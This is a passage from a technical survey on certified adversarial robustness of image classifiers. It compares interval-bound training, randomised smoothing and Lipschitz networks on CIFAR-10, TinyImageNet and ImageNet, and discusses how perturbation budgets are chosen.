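Loss fusion is much less useful for certifying a trained network, because S can have the same value whether the prediction is right or wrong. If all 199 rivals on TinyImageNet have a margin of 1, the prediction is correct and S is about 74. A single rival with a margin of −4.3 makes the prediction wrong, yet it gives the same S when the other rivals contribute negligibly. A verifier therefore still has to check the margins themselves.

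On CIFAR-10 with CNN7, loss fusion cut the time per epoch from 56 to 33 seconds and halved memory use. On TinyImageNet, training without loss fusion ran out of memory on four GPUs. With loss fusion, an epoch took 163 seconds, compared with 57 for normal training and 112 for IBP.

Xu and colleagues' best TinyImageNet network, a wide residual network, reached 27.82% clean accuracy and 15.86% certified accuracy. IBP training gave the same architecture 26.46% and 14.85%. Xu and colleagues' CNN7 reached 12.69% certified accuracy, while a CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained five years later with the same kind of bound reached 22.14%. Improvements in initialisation, regularisation and tuning evidently mattered more than the choice of bound, which had gained Xu and colleagues one point over IBP.

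### Results on TinyImageNet

All the networks in the table are CNN7s except SortNet, which here has a small ordinary network on top. The attacks differ slightly between sources.

| Training | Source | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | – | 25.69 | – | 18.18 |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 26.77 | 19.84 | 19.82 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 30.58 | 21.16 | 20.96 |
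| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 28.64 | 21.71 | 21.58 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Mao and colleagues | 28.44 | 22.31 | 22.14 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 30.63 | 22.57 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 43.78 | 32.30 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP certifies 2.3 points more than IBP and also beats the newer SABR and TAPS, whereas on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it certified almost three points less than IBP.

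MTL-IBP brought the largest improvement, certifying almost eight percentage points more than IBP. The two distillation methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, certified at most 46 more images out of 10,000 than MTL-IBP, and that gain is uncertain. MTL-IBP averaged 27.49% over three runs, and CC-Dist averaged 27.61% over six. AD-CERT certified 27.68% in a second run that used an untuned value for one setting. The three methods may certify equally well.

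CC-Dist's clean accuracy is almost eight points above MTL-IBP's and only about four below that of a normally trained CNN7. Some of the gain over MTL-IBP comes from giving the interval bounds less weight. De Palma also retrained CC-IBP, the method without a teacher, lowering its interval weight from the earlier 0.01 to 0.003. This network reached 41.28% clean accuracy and 26.53% certified accuracy. As on CIFAR-10, De Palma chose the settings using the evaluation images.

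A stronger teacher did not improve the student. De Palma tried an 18-layer residual network that was about four percentage points more accurate than the usual CNN7 teacher, both on clean images and under attack. The student's clean accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy from 27.40% to 26.09%. The residual teacher was trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the CNN7, so training it longer might change the result.

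Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in Mao and colleagues' library. Its clean accuracy (43.79%) and accuracy under attack (32.66%) were close to De Palma's, but its certified accuracy was only 23.57%. The same thing had happened on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Results on downscaled ImageNet

Far fewer researchers have tested methods on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. De Palma collected the published results and added two:

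| Training | Year | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2020 | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| SortNet | 2022 | 14.79 | 9.54 |
| SABR | 2023 | 20.33 | 12.39 |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| CC-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 25.94 | 13.69 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.17 | 13.96 |

Certified accuracy has more than doubled since 2018, but CC-Dist still certifies only 6,980 of the 50,000 validation images. That is about half of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 64% on TinyImageNet. Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 14.12% certified accuracy and CC-IBP averaged 13.56%, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Distillation therefore seems to raise certified accuracy here by about half a percentage point.

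CC-Dist is 17.87% accurate under AutoAttack, more than seven points below its attack-trained teacher, compared with a gap of less than two points on TinyImageNet. Even a verifier that could decide every case could not raise CC-Dist's certified accuracy above 17.87%, so a large part of the gap comes from training.

### Training and verification times

Training CC-Dist on downscaled ImageNet took just under four days on one graphics card, plus about 30 hours for the teacher. Verification took roughly 12 days, averaging about 20 seconds per image. Misclassified images don't need to be verified, so most of this time was spent on the 28% that the network classified correctly. De Palma repeated the experiment six times each for CC-Dist and CC-IBP, but left downscaled ImageNet out of the tests with SABR and MTL-IBP because of the computation required.

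The number of classes also affects branch and bound. De Palma's verifier searches for the lowest of all the margins at once, and computes this minimum by attaching extra ReLUs to the network. For two margins, for example,

$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

With 999 margins, this would add hundreds of ReLUs to every problem. So the verifier first runs IBP and CROWN, drops every margin they prove positive, and adds ReLUs only for the rest.

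Verification time on TinyImageNet can vary greatly with how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues certified their MTL-IBP network in about an hour and a half, while De Palma estimates just over three days for CC-Dist. The hardware and verifiers differed, but the networks were also trained with different weights on the interval bounds, 0.05 for MTL-IBP and 0.005 for CC-Dist. With the smaller weight, CC-Dist gained almost eight points of clean accuracy but needed far more branch and bound to verify.

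Some training methods also slow down as classes are added. TAPS does because it runs a separate attack for each class. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues limited the attacked part of the network to a single ReLU layer, but training still took about 78 hours, compared with 19 for IBP. SortNet avoids both problems. The larger of its two downscaled ImageNet versions trained in four days on two graphics cards, about seven times faster than Xu and colleagues' network.

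### What a guarantee at 1/255 covers

A certificate at 1/255 covers rounding differences of one level in the stored colour values, which can arise when software converts an image between formats. It also covers the common practice of hiding a message in the lowest bit of every value. JPEG compression often changes values by more than one level, so the certificate usually does not cover it.

The guarantee is weak against a deliberate attacker, who can change pixels by more than one level. A change of two or three levels is still very hard to see, and the certificate does not cover it.

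Yet perturbations of one level can substantially reduce accuracy, even in networks trained against such attacks. On TinyImageNet, they lower the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN7 from 46.78% to 33.16%. On downscaled ImageNet, they make De Palma's adversarially trained network misclassify more than a third of the images it otherwise gets right.

### Vision transformers and full-size images

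Xu and colleagues' software can automatically compute linear bounds for almost any network, including transformers. Attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, so the verifier has to relax products as well as activation functions. They tested transformers on text instead of images. A small sentiment classifier for film reviews had a clean accuracy of 78.5%, and they certified 77.4% of the test sentences against replacing up to six words with synonyms.

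The closest deterministic L-infinity results for vision transformers are the proofs from the 2026 verification competition. These proofs cover only preselected CIFAR-10 images, so they do not give a certified accuracy for a whole test set.

Nobody seems to have published a deterministic L-infinity certified accuracy for networks that process full-size ImageNet images either. The usual input is 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, about 12 times as many as in the downscaled images. Every convolutional layer grows by a similar factor, and De Palma's verification already took 12 days on the small images.

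In principle, a certificate for a small image can apply to a larger one. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph by replacing each block of pixels with its average, then classifies the result. If no value in the photograph changes by more than 1/255, no average changes by more than 1/255, so the small image's certificate also holds for the full-size photograph. Some other resizing methods, such as bicubic interpolation, use negative weights and can amplify the change. Shrinking also discards detail, and the best certifiable network at 64 × 64 pixels classifies only 28% of images correctly. To certify classifiers that use the full resolution, researchers usually use randomised smoothing, which does not need bounds on individual neurons.

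## Randomised smoothing and the cost of dimension

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size or design because it uses only the classes that a network assigns to noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and used it to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs. Their certificates limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Dividing that limit by the square root of the number of input values gives an L-infinity budget.

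### The vote over noisy copies

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the original network f, called the base classifier, is most likely to choose when every input value has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same prediction for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

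$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice they set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the top class wins 90% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the worst possible base classifier. Among classifiers that give the top class 90% of the votes at x, the one that loses the most votes when the image moves in a given direction has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. This boundary must be 1.28σ from x for 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side. If the image moves less than that, it stays on the correct side, and so do more than half of its noisy copies. Any other base classifier with the same vote at x keeps at least as many votes.

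The formula is also the best possible for Gaussian noise when only the vote shares are known. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares would make g change its prediction. The vote shares therefore certify exactly the perturbations in a Euclidean ball of radius R.

### Sampling and its costs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. If the limit is one half or less, the program abstains. They used the usual error limit of 0.1% per image, so a test set of 10,000 images should have at most ten false certificates on average.

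Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the confidence limit is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Extra samples increase this radius very slowly. Certifying a much larger radius takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 images. At 15 seconds per image, the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours, less than the 75 hours that branch and bound took on the MTL-IBP network at 2/255. But a smoothed classifier needs many noisy copies of an image even for a prediction without a certificate. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker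 can make the program abstain by moving an image, within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

### From a Euclidean radius to an L-infinity budget

The points of the L-infinity ball farthest from the image are its corners, where all d inputs change by the full ε. Their Euclidean distance from the image is ε√d. A Euclidean radius r therefore certifies an L-infinity budget of

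$$\varepsilon=\frac{r}{\sqrt d}$$

The table shows the Euclidean radius that each standard budget requires and the least noise at which a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the input certifies that radius.

| Dataset | Budget | √d | Euclidean radius needed | Smallest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 28 | 8.4 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.4 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
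| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 110.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1/255 | 388.0 | 1.52 | 0.40 |

The Euclidean ball is far larger than the L-infinity ball inside it. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the Euclidean ball contains images in which a single colour value has changed by 0.43, about 55 times that radius.

Converting Euclidean certificates to L-infinity ones is useless on MNIST at 0.3, whatever the noise, because it requires a Euclidean radius of 8.4. A typical digit image has a Euclidean length of about 9, and pixel values are never negative, so two such images are at most about 12.7 apart. Balls of radius 8.4 around them overlap, and a classifier can't give two different answers at the same point, so two typical digits of different classes can't both be certified at this radius. Interval training, by contrast, certifies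 more than 93% of the test images at the same L-infinity budget.

CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is much more favourable. With σ = 0.25, the correct class needs about 96% of the votes. With σ = 0.12, the images are clearer, but at most three of the 100,000 copies may go to another class. At 8/255, reaching the same 96% threshold requires σ = 1, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range from black to white.

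### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial training, with the attack aimed at the smoothed classifier. The attack perturbs each image to lower the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies. Training then uses noisy versions of the perturbed image. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates.

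Their best network at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 86.2% and a certified accuracy of 68.2%. The best deterministic method at this budget, AD-CERT, has a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The smoothed network is seven years older, but its certified accuracy is about three points higher and its clean accuracy about seven points higher.

The comparison favours smoothing in several ways. Its certificates are probabilistic, and its network has 110 layers, compared with seven in CNN7. Salman and colleagues also chose the best of their models, including some pre-trained on downscaled ImageNet or trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images. The extra data raised certified accuracy by seven or eight points at a radius of 0.25 and by four or five at 0.5. If the gain was similar at 0.43, smoothing with CIFAR-10 data alone would have certified between 60% and 64%, slightly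 less than AD-CERT.

Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 through smoothing requires an L2 radius of 1.74. At an L2 radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the test images, or 25% with extra data, well below the 40.39% that SortNet certifies at 8/255.

On full-size ImageNet, their best network at an L-infinity radius of about 1/255 had 54.6% clean accuracy and 38.2% certified accuracy. They tested 500 images, so sampling error alone is about four points either way. The best deterministic certified accuracy on downscaled ImageNet is 13.96%, for a much smaller network that takes 64 × 64 pixel images as input. Smoothing benefits greatly here because it can use a large standard network at full resolution.

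### Removing the noise before classifying

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) builds the base classifier from two models, a diffusion model that removes the noise and an ordinary classifier that labels the cleaned image. Diffusion models learn to reverse the addition of Gaussian noise, so a publicly available one can be used without further training. The formula for R holds for any base classifier, including this combination.

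*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes part of the accuracy loss in diffusion-denoised smoothing to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. These errors make the denoised images differ from the images the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand them improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

These are Euclidean certificates, so the same conversion applies. A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 becomes an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255. Better denoising raises the vote for the correct class but does not change the factor of √d. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which proposes a method with many denoising steps, still describes smoothing as limited to small attacks and as reducing clean accuracy.

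### Would another kind of noise work better?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits the Euclidean norm. Three papers in 2020 found that, for the L-infinity norm, no distribution can do much better than Gaussian noise as the number of inputs grows.

Yang, Duan and colleagues proved the most general result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020). They allowed any noise distribution, even a different one for every input, under two conditions. First, a vote share above one half by a fixed amount must guarantee a radius of ε, whatever the base classifier. Second, any two inputs at a distance of at least 1 must remain distinguishable after the noise is applied. Without the second condition, unlimited noise would make every prediction stable but useless. They proved that under these conditions ε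 in the L-infinity norm can be at most a constant divided by √d, a rate that Gaussian noise already achieves.

Yang and colleagues also worked out which shape of noise is best for barely certifiable images. For L-infinity perturbations of two inputs, the noise distribution's contours should be rhombuses. With thousands of inputs, the best contours are polytopes that are hard to sample from, but spheres approximate them well. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, noise with spherical contours gave better L-infinity certificates than noise with cubic contours.

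Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar limit in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* by asking how much noise a certificate needs. If the guarantee must hold for every base classifier, the noise distribution has to stay nearly the same after any allowed shift. Shifts to the corners of the L-infinity ball have length ε√d. With four inputs, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) point to corners and are perpendicular to each other. For any d, the ball contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts whose lengths are within a constant factor of ε√d. The noise must spread over a distance proportional to ε√d along each of them, so its average variance per input must grow in proportion to ε²d.

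*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) covers narrower classes of noise distribution. For these, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius again shrinks as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe growth with dimension, but their constants can be weak at realistic image sizes. To certify a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 whenever its top class leads by half of the votes, Gaussian smoothing needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 per colour value, whereas Blum and colleagues' explicit bound requires only about 0.09. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the true requirement may be much closer to 2.6, but their theorem alone does not rule out a far better distribution for images this small.

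The second condition requires the noise to keep two images distinguishable even if they differ only in one pixel, which is black in one and white in the other, because their L-infinity distance is 1. Yang and colleagues call this condition very mild, but photographs of different objects usually differ in many pixels. Suppose someone enlarges a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. Averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so the classifier can tolerate four times as much noise as before, and the growing noise that Blum and colleagues require does no harm. The Euclidean radius can then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues used the same idea to argue that smoothing need not get worse at higher resolutions.

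*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes varying the noise from image to image. This may improve results, but Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies to such noise. However, the theorem assumes that the verifier uses only the probability of the correct class, and Yang and colleagues point out that more information about the base classifier could give better certificates. One earlier method that used such information was about 100 times slower.

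Double sampling, a newer method, also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, presents it as the first method to refute the belief that certificates from votes are inherently loose. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, calls double sampling a possible solution to the dimension problem, but finds that researchers have done much more to analyse the problem than to solve it.

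*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from an upper bound on the Euclidean radius of 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. Like the 3.8σ limit from sampling, it caps the radius relative to the noise level. Despite its 1/√d factor, it does not imply that the Euclidean radius must shrink as images grow.

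### Large 1-Lipschitz networks

Deterministic Euclidean certificates avoid sampling but need the same conversion. Brau and colleagues explain that if a network's scores are 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest such networks. Their layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and apply absolute values, which never increase the distance between two inputs. The networks combine neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The training method keeps the matrices orthogonal with little extra computation, which let the team build networks with up to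 two billion weights.

On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million weights, trained with additional generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. Dividing the radius by 55.4 gives an L-infinity budget of 1.95/255. AD-CERT, trained without generated images, has about nine points higher certified accuracy at the slightly larger budget of 2/255, but its clean accuracy is more than 13 points lower.

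Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt for Euclidean perturbations, and its layers can increase the largest change in any single coordinate. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the perturbation (ε, ε) into (√2ε, 0). With d inputs, an orthogonal matrix can increase the largest change by a factor of up to √d, while a distance neuron cannot increase it.

On ImageNet, the version with two billion weights reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1. For 224 × 224 images, that radius converts to an L-infinity radius of about 0.66/255, below the standard budget of 1/255. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at the same Euclidean radius in 2019, with probabilistic certificates.

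## How the budget is chosen for each dataset and network

A certificate at 8/255 covers more perturbed versions of an image than one at 2/255, but neither budget comes from a theory of what a classifier should withstand. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 as the budgets that had become standard. They knew of no published reasons for these choices.

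### Where the standard budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They argued in general terms that images in a small ball look the same to a person, which supports having a limit but not either number in particular. Wong and Kolter tested their first certificates on MNIST at 0.1, as did Raghunathan and colleagues. In 2018, Wong and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 at both 2/255 and 8/255, and Gowal and colleagues tested downscaled ImageNet at 1/255. Xu and colleagues used 1/255 for TinyImageNet in 2020.

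The smaller budgets probably reflect what the methods of the time could certify. Wong and colleagues' linear bounds, for example, worked far better on MNIST at 0.1 than at 0.3. On the ImageNet variants, 1/255 is a natural minimum, because a smaller ball contains no 8-bit image except the original.

Once a budget is standard, researchers have to report results at that budget to compare with earlier work. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway.

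### Pixel scales and normalisation

A budget is defined relative to a pixel scale, and converting between scales can change it slightly. Many papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. Image files store pixel values as integers, so a ball of radius 0.031 includes only files whose pixels differ from the original by at most seven levels, instead of eight.

Normalisation can cause much larger errors. Many programs subtract a mean μ from every pixel value and divide by a standard deviation s before the first layer:

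$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{s},\qquad \varepsilon_z=\frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

On MNIST, the standard deviation s used for normalisation is about 0.31, so a pixel budget of 0.1 becomes 0.32 after normalisation. Applying 0.1 to the normalised values by mistake tests a pixel budget of only 0.031 and makes certified accuracy look far too high. Colour images usually have a separate s for each colour channel, so a single budget after normalisation corresponds to three slightly different pixel budgets. Treating normalisation as the network's first layer avoids both problems, because the verifier then receives ordinary pixel values.

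In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) normalised their MNIST images and tested budgets from 0.006 to 0.008. A budget of 0.007 is 1.8/255 if it applies to pixels, but about 0.55/255 if it applies to values normalised in the usual way.

Another convention is to clip each input interval to the valid pixel range. With a budget of 0.3, the interval around a black pixel runs from −0.3 to 0.3, but no image has a negative pixel value. A verifier can therefore use the interval from 0 to 0.3 and still cover every real image. Since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, clipping roughly halves the width of most input intervals.

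### Limits that apply to every classifier

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier assigns this picture to one class, so it can certify only images of that class. On MNIST, where 1 is the most common digit in the test set, certified accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 11.35%. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of test images in each class, it cannot exceed 10%.

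Two similar images of different classes set a lower limit. Let a and b be the images, and let D be their L-infinity distance, the largest difference between corresponding values. Their midpoint c is the average of the two, so

$$|c_i-a_i|=|c_i-b_i|=\tfrac12|a_i-b_i|\le \tfrac{D}{2}\quad\text{for every } i$$

Once ε reaches D/2, both balls contain c. Certifying both images would require the classifier to assign c to two different classes, so at most one of them can be certified.

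Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances by exact search. (They are a different group from Yang, Duan and colleagues, who proved the limit on smoothing.) On MNIST, the closest two training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, and the closest test and training images of different classes are 0.812 apart. On CIFAR-10, these distances are 0.212 and 0.220. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) lists the same two distances for MNIST.

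Risse and colleagues found larger minimum distances, 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. They compared only 10,000 images from each dataset, and a smaller sample contains fewer close pairs. For TinyImageNet, they compared 98,139 images and also found a minimum of 0.27. The table uses this figure for TinyImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, it uses the training-set figures from Yang and colleagues.

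| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Standard budget | Budget as a share of half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 27% |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 2/255 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 8/255 | 30% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 | 1/255 | 3% |

All the standard budgets are below the limit, and 0.3 on MNIST is the closest to it. Some researchers also use 0.4 on MNIST, which is above the limit, so no classifier can certify every training image at that budget. But half of the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.406, so the training images do not rule out certifying any individual test image at 0.4.

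Risse and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 classifiers must sacrifice accuracy or robustness once the budget reaches about 0.25, where an attacker can turn one image into another of a different class. But the conflict starts at half the distance between the two images, where an attacker can move both to the same midpoint.

Some other datasets have smaller distances between classes. In a collection of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.07, half of which is 0.035, barely above 8/255. Errors in the labels can reduce the distance to zero. The house-number dataset SVHN contains one image twice, with different labels, so no classifier can get both copies right. Yang and colleagues removed this pair and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images, which raised the smallest distance to 0.094.

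### How much class separation means

Below the limit, a perfect classifier exists for the images in the dataset, such as Zhang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour network. Yang and colleagues also included the test images in training to check that ordinary network designs can fit the data robustly. Under attack, these networks were 99.98% accurate on MNIST at 0.1 and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Because the networks were trained on the test images, these figures don't measure how well they would classify new ones.

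A large L-infinity distance between two photographs is also unsurprising, because photographs with 3,072 values each will almost always differ strongly in at least one of them. When Yang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Photographs of the same kind of object are therefore typically about as far apart as photographs of different kinds.

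Separation also gives little guidance on which budget to choose below the limit. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compares the limit with the training perturbation size that gives the best overall accuracy. That size was about twice the limit on a toy dataset with two inputs and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

### Whether people still see the same class

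Class separation compares existing images, so it does not show whether a perturbed image still looks like its original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their large network, trained against attacks, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and misclassified 2,629 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images and rated their confidence as low or high.

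On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people did clearly better on the unperturbed versions but still made mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

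If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The team also extrapolated from networks of many sizes and predicted that the accuracy of attack-trained networks would level off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure depends on three raters and on images chosen to fool one network.

For the 727 invalid images, a certificate at 8/255 would guarantee the original label even for a picture that people no longer recognise as that class. These images make up 7.3% of the test set, so 100% certified accuracy at this budget would be undesirable. The true share could be higher, because the attack was designed to fool a network and nobody rated the 7,371 images on which it failed. It could also be lower, because some originals were hard to recognise and all three raters were on the research team.

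The best deterministic certified accuracy at 8/255 is about 42%, far below this limit, so the limit does not explain the current results. It should matter less at 2/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

Whether an attack also fools people depends on the kind of network it targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments with larger photographs in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had to answer quickly, while attacks on robust networks fooled them even when they had plenty of time.

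### Fitting the budget to the network

Researchers comparing verifiers often choose the budget to suit the network, because a budget that is too small or too large does not separate strong verifiers from weak ones. A quick linear bound certifies every image if the budget is too small, and PGD finds an adversarial example for every image if it is too large.

VNN-COMP benchmarks avoid these extremes in several ways. The vision transformer benchmark keeps the budget fixed and leaves out images that were too easy or too hard. For a benchmark on electricity grids, the perturbation size was adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer found a violation easily. A benchmark on traffic signs includes five budgets for every image, from 1 to 15 levels.

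*VNN* (2023), which presents a method for making trained networks easier to verify, also chooses budgets based on how robust the networks are. The largest budget is 0.1 for MNIST, 0.01 for recordings of brain activity and 0.2 for recordings of heartbeats. Certified accuracy at a budget chosen this way can show that one verifier or training method is better than another, but it does not show that the network is robust enough for any particular use.

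A budget of intermediate difficulty also magnifies small differences between networks. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network. They chose the range of budgets so that most predictions could be certified at the smallest budget and few at the largest.

| Budget | Average certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
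|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The standard deviation in clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. Raising the budget from 0.007 to 0.008 lowers average certified accuracy by 32 points, so a seed that increases every image's largest certifiable budget by 0.001 would raise certified accuracy at 0.008 by roughly 32 points.

Le and Cao conclude that published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing unless researchers report the variation between seeds. More repeated runs would help, but the amount of variation Le and Cao found does not carry over to certified training, because their networks had no robust training and their budgets lay where certified accuracy falls most steeply. In Mao and colleagues' repeated runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard deviations in certified accuracy were below 0.4 points.

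### The largest certifiable budget for each image

Instead of fixing ε in advance, a researcher can find the largest budget at which each prediction is robust. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this the critical ε of an image:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\sup\{\varepsilon : m(x')>0\ \text{ for every } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\}$$

The distribution of these values over a test set determines the curve of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose critical value is above ε.

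A complete verifier can find the critical value by binary search, because a certificate at one budget also holds at every smaller one. Bosman and colleagues used 200 candidate budgets from 0.001 to 0.399 and tested two at a time. If the verifier is testing 0.1 and 0.2, for example, it can stop the run at 0.1 once it certifies the image at 0.2, or stop the run at 0.2 once it finds an adversarial example at 0.1. Running two tests at once also helps when one run is very slow, which would hold up an ordinary binary search.

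On 12 normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks, the search needed an average of about 12 verification runs per image and took nearly two hours, compared with 2.7 hours when testing one budget at a time. In 61 of 2,301 searches, the verifier failed to decide some budgets next to the critical value, usually because it ran out of time or memory. In those cases, the researchers recorded the largest budget the verifier had certified.

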